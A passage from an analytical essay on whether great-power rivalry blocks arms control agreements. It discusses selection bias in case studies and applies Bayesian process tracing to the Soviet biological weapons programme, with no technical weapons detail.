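| Missile defence left out | 4 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention a failure | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
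| Biological Weapons Convention a failure, missile defence left out | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Ozone agreement moved to high rivalry | 6 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Nuclear cuts of the 1990s count as cooperation | 5 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Test ban, Non-Proliferation Treaty and missile defence treaty all failures | 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Those three and the Biological Weapons Convention all failures | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

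If we count the Biological Weapons Convention as a failure, cooperation is equally common under high and low rivalry. Rivalry looks very harmful only in the last two rows, which are close to Uchaev and Kvartalnov's view that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Whether the pattern appears can therefore depend on how a reader judges four treaties.

### Problems with the choice of cases

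Scholars who study only one kind of outcome can easily mistake a common condition for a cause. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) notes that the governments of fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all kept tight control over workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a wider sample of developing countries it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

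Sears includes successes, so he avoids the simplest form of the mistake of judging from failures alone. But his ten episodes all date from after 1941, and Washington had a serious rival for most of that time. If rivalry was present in 80 per cent of all episodes and made no difference to the outcome, it would still be present in about 80 per cent of the failures. The same caution applies to Deogin's observation that national securitization prevailed in every significant failure. Showing that securitization matters would require finding that it prevailed less often in the successes, but officials also talked a great deal about national security when they negotiated the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972.

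The cases are few, and several share a cause. Zanders counted only four treaties that abolish a whole type of weapon, covering biological weapons, intermediate-range missiles, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. The superpowers signed the missile defence treaty six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention, during the same thaw in their relations. In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in March, rejected the text on biological weapons in July and announced its withdrawal from the missile defence treaty in December. These three failures under low rivalry may all stem from Bush's election and so amount to one case, although the Senate had turned against Kyoto's terms well before he took office.

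It is also easy to infer the cause from the outcome it is meant to explain. The abstract on *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* identifies "great power consensus or rivalry" as the central dynamic behind success and failure. If the only evidence of consensus is a signed treaty, this explanation is nearly circular. Treaties can also be misleading evidence, since the signatures of 1972 suggest a consensus on biological weapons that did not exist in Moscow. A historian could make the same mistake with rivalry by calling 1972 a year of low rivalry because the superpowers were signing treaties. Evidence of consensus or rivalry has to date from before the negotiations ended.

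*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that debates about this bias sometimes stall over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare, though both questions are crucial. How Sears codes an outcome depends on what counts as a sufficient response. He coded nuclear winter as a success or partial success and the prohibition of nuclear weapons as a failure, though the great powers kept many of the same warheads in both cases. They had reduced their arsenals, but if success required leaving too few warheads to cause a nuclear winter, both cases would probably be failures.

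### What evidence about decisions can add

The outcome of a case does not help us choose between two explanations that both predict it. Records of how leaders made their decisions may help, because the explanations often predict different records. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) uses a form of Bayes' rule to set out this reasoning for process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single case against detailed evidence about how it unfolded.

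Take the Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme. Let *F* be the hypothesis that fear of foreign enemies was the main cause, and *A* the hypothesis that it was mainly the ambition of scientists and officers. For any piece of evidence *E*,

*P*(*A* | *E*) / *P*(*F* | *E*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*F*)] × [*P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *F*)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the evidence under *A* divided by its probability under *F*. Suppose a historian starts with even odds and thinks that either cause had an 80 per cent chance of producing a huge programme. Learning that the programme existed multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and leaves them even. The programme's size would not help if it was equally likely under both explanations.

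The story of Yuri Ovchinnikov is more informative. He was a biochemist and Politburo adviser who wanted money for genetic research. The Soviet Union was far behind in genetics, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an opponent of the modern science. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that he would have said this if ambition was the main cause, and a 10 per cent chance if fear was. The odds then move from even to 4 to 1 in favour of ambition.

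Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that former colleagues would tell the story even if Ovchinnikov never said it. The chance of hearing it is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 under *A* and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 under *F*, so the odds rise only to about 1.9 to 1 in favour of *A*.

The end of the Cold War adds evidence. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed, and his military officials routinely lied to him. Boris Yeltsin then promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but did neither, according to Leitenberg. If the programme had a 60 per cent chance of surviving the end of the rivalry under *A* and a 20 per cent chance under *F*, its survival triples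 the odds of *A* over *F* to about 5.6 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning such probabilities in historical research is inevitably somewhat arbitrary. The numbers still show where historians disagree. A historian who thinks that frightened generals would have been just as likely to keep the programme after 1990 should leave the odds at 1.9 to 1.

The two explanations also overlap. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

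- The older weapons programme gave supporters of a new one an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists lobbied the Politburo.
- The armed forces tended to copy any new Western technology.
- The General Staff thought the weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- Officials expected to be able to keep the programme secret.

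The scientists got their money partly by warning that the Americans were working on such weapons, so fear helped their ambition succeed. When causes overlap in this way, Fairfield and Charman suggest comparing hypotheses about how much each contributed, ranging from mainly one, to both equally, to mainly the other.

American deception may have added to that fear. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States had secretly kept an offensive programme. In a 2012 book, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. But in his 2014 account, Leitenberg concluded from interviews that it did not affect the decision, and he found no mention of it in Central Committee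 documents from 1986 to 1992. Its absence from those documents is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier.

### Rivalry as a limit on how far agreements go

The best reply to the evidence in the first table is that rivalry limits how much great powers will give up or reveal, but does not always prevent them from agreeing. If this weaker claim is right, rivals will mostly sign agreements that require them to give up little or that they can check from outside. Agreements should become more demanding as rivalry fades, and weaken or lapse when it returns.

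The agreements fit these predictions fairly well. None of the five agreements reached under high rivalry required either superpower to let foreign inspectors into its weapons facilities. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) describes the Biological Weapons Convention as crippled by compromises that the great powers made for their own security during the Cold War. Leitenberg's two examples are the ban on biological weapons research and the provision for inspections in Britain's draft, both of which American and Soviet negotiators removed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons came as the rivalry was fading or over, and both provided for inspections. After relations worsened again, the missile treaty collapsed in 2019 and New START expired in 2026.

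But this comparison leaves out failed negotiations, which is the mistake Geddes warned about. In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to its military biological sites. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling the talks that followed until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. In 2001 the United States rejected the wider inspection scheme. Less rivalry may make demanding agreements possible, but other obstacles can still prevent them.

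The weaker claim would be in doubt if two hostile great powers opened their most secret weapons sites to each other, or gave up a weapon that both considered essential. The claim could still explain much of what worried Sears. If most of the danger comes from the weapons that great powers value most, rivals could sign many treaties and leave humanity almost as exposed as before.

Either rivalry or the difficulty of verification would explain why enemies avoid agreements that need inspectors. Weapons that satellites can count help distinguish the two explanations. In 1972 the superpowers froze their land-based long-range missile launchers at more than 1,000 each. They could have verified a cut of one half about as easily as a freeze, so the difficulty of verification does not explain why they settled for a freeze. Rivalry might explain it, but so might the armed forces' reluctance to give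 up their missiles.
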